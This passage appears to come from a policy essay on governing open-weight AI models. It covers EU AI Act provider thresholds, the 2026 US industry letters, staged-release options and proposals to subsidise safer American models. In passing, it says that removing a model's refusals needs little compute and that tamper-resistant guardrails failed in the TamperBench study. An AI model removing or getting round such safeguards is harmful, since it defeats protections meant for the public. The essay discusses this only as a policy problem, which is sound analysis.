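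Some open-weight licences do not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence is ineligible if it adds restrictions above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Z.ai's MIT licence for GLM-5.2 should qualify. Kimi K3's licence probably does not, because it requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

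The exemption also does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual formula, K3 would exceed that threshold if trained on about 16 trillion tokens. The larger Apertus 1.5 was trained on 17 trillion but stays below the threshold, at about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, because it has fewer active parameters. A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. After a provider publishes the weights, protecting them against theft makes little sense, and the provider cannot directly see most incidents.

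The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps providers meet these duties, takes some account of this problem. Özcan and colleagues note that it encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could comply by deleting its download page for K3, but a hospital's existing copy would keep working, and the request would not by itself make that copy unlawful.

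A developer can pass some of its duties to European users by refusing to supply Europe. If a model's licence clearly excludes the EU but a company in Lyon builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The company would then have to document the model without having seen how it was trained.

### When a holder becomes a provider

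Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. A justice ministry, for example, might modify a model with 37 billion active parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would use less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the original computing. Continued pretraining on 140 billion tokens, the size of Poland's corpus, would use about 0.9 per cent. The ministry would reach the threshold only after training on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $9 million in chip time.

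Many developers do not disclose how much computing they used. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the guidelines set a fixed limit of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The Polish-sized job takes 3.1 × 10²² operations, just under the lower limit of 3.3 × 10²². Thomson Reuters trained on up to 368 chips for three weeks, which would take about 1.7 × 10²³ operations if all the chips ran throughout at the speed assumed in that example. That is five times the lower limit, but it may well be less than a third of what Alibaba used to train Qwen. So whether a company counts as a provider could depend on a figure its supplier never published.

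An organisation that changes an ordinary model enough to become its new provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the model is classed as a systemic risk, the organisation takes on the full set of safety duties. A model used purely for internal work falls outside these rules if that work is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights. A ministry that uses a model to summarise its own archives would probably meet these conditions, but one that uses it to draft court decisions probably would not. The Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security.

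A holder's legal duties often depend more on how it uses the model than on how it trained it. A benefits office that uses AI to assess claims is running a high-risk system, and an open-source licence does not remove its duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like this one, to as late as December 2027.

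The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. Deliberately removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original, so doing it would not make someone the provider of a new model. The main benefit of the one-third threshold seems to be that it spares small organisations paperwork for routine fine-tuning.

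### The July 2026 letters

The prospect of American restrictions prompted two public appeals within three days. The first was a letter to President Trump, dated 22 July, from the Little Tech Association. Nearly 200 companies signed it, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. According to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026), they warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic. A start-up whose product depends on cheap tokens could immediately lose its profit if it had to switch to a closed model. It could switch to American open weights instead, but would probably have to accept a weaker model and repeat its fine-tuning.

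Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement dated 24 July, makes a broader case for open weights and does not mention China. It says they let customers keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. On security, it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that closed models can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

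The statement concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it opposes a ban and asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works better for hacking than for biological risks, where governments cannot safely wait for harm to be demonstrated.

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed later, and by August there were about 270 signatories. Many of them profit when models are free, since they sell chips, cloud computing or products built on models. DoorDash, one of the companies the House committees investigated, also signed, as did CrowdStrike, despite its findings about DeepSeek's code.

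### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the government

In 2024, OpenAI argued to NTIA for keeping models closed, saying it had worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without using its service. NTIA accepted the example but noted that it also showed adversaries using closed models when open ones were available.

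In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and recommended that the government consider banning its models and those of similar Chinese developers. In its own submission that month, Anthropic asked the government to build the capacity to test both domestic and foreign models for national security risks. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and signed the joint statement a year later. These actions are compatible with its March submission, because a company can support publishing weights in general and still want to exclude Chinese competitors.

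Anthropic did not sign the joint statement. The start-ups point out that Anthropic would gain customers if Chinese models disappeared from the American market, but that does not address its concern about testing. The statement also supports evaluation and red-teaming, though it does not specify who should have the power to stop a release when a test goes badly.

The two sides disagree less about distillation. The statement defends it as a common technique but accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction. Developers of closed models can also act against extraction without a new law. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic began stopping Claude's users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

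### Between full release and none

Özcan and colleagues reject a simple choice between open and closed. They want developers to open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and to restrict it when there is a credible threat of misuse. Developers have already tried several intermediate steps:

| Step | Example | What the developer can still withhold | What a foreign ministry gets |
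|---|---|---|---|
| A service for vetted users | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | All access | Use of the model, if approved, until someone withdraws it |
| Weights for vetted recipients | Meta's first LLaMA, 2023 | Little, if anyone leaks them | Its own copy, if approved |
| Smaller versions first | OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions | A weak copy first, then stronger ones |
| A service first, weights later | Kimi K3, after 11 days | The weights, until publication | A full copy after a delay |

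Sharing weights only with approved researchers is a fragile safeguard. Meta did this with LLaMA, and within about a week someone had put the weights on the public internet. A hosted service for vetted users is much easier to control, but it gives a foreign ministry no more independence than any other API. Governments may also take over the vetting, as the White House reportedly did in July. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen who could use their strongest cyber models through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*.

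Delaying the release of the weights best fits the evidence on hacking, and it still lets holders get the model eventually. Developers could use the delay to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, but somebody has to decide in advance which result would stop the release. There is no common standard for this, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Developers should not be the only ones to judge such tests, because they have money at stake.

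Governments could also require companies that host models such as K3 to run a guard model, keep logs and close suspicious accounts, much as closed developers do. K3 needs so much hardware that most criminals would find it easier to rent access than to run the model themselves. The rule would not cover privately run copies. That would exempt a ministry running its own copy, but it would also miss small models run on a desktop graphics card. The rule would also push some users towards hosts in countries without it, and a national computing centre that served other bodies might have to comply as a host.

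### Paying for safer American models

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes countering risky Chinese releases with better American ones. If the United States banned open weights, other countries would still download Chinese models, and American developers would lose the chance to spread safer methods through their own releases. Closed American models cannot fully replace open ones, which are often cheaper and let companies keep their data on their own systems.

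Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories that deliver open-weight models meeting set standards for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Federal agencies that benefit most from running their own models would give preference to secure American open weights. Closed developers could also sell distillation rights, which would let American open-weight laboratories train on the outputs of the best closed models.

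The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) instead proposes a legal incentive, a "safe harbor" for open weights. Safe harbours generally protect those who meet certain conditions from some kinds of legal liability.

Hedlin's plan would give foreign holders a second strong source of weights, which would be very useful if Beijing began to refuse licences. Its safety benefit is less certain. Hedlin hopes American researchers will develop guardrails that users cannot easily remove, but none of the defences in the TamperBench study withstood tampering. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data looks more promising. But an American model stronger than K3.1 Pro would give hackers a better model to download. The government would therefore have to make the safety standard as demanding as the performance standard, and refuse to pay for a model that failed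 it.

### Can one country control publication?

If the US government had forbidden Amazon to release Ergo, it would barely have hindered attackers, because the stronger K3.1 Pro was already available, but holders of open weights outside the US would have lost their best alternative to a Chinese supplier. As long as Chinese developers publish stronger models than American ones do, a US ban on publishing weights would mostly hurt people who prefer American weights.

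Stopping Americans from downloading Chinese weights would be harder still. NTIA noted in 2024 that a country that prohibits open weights while others allow them has to block the foreign websites that host them, and it feared that this would split the internet. The United States could more easily order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models from its site, which would affect everyone around the world who downloads them there. But developers could move to Chinese sites, and users could share copies.

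Joint control by the United States and China would be more effective, since no other country has published a model near the frontier. South Korea's Motif 3, the best model from any other country this summer, was well behind. Both governments also have legal tools to start from, namely China's draft licences and US export law. Hedlin argues that they could agree more easily if both had frontier open-weight models, because each would be giving up something comparable. An American proposal to limit only what China publishes would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor.

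Such an agreement would slow both attackers and holders. The two producer states could make it without asking the countries that depend on the weights. Those countries would then have only the copies they had already stored and whatever access the producer states chose to sell them.
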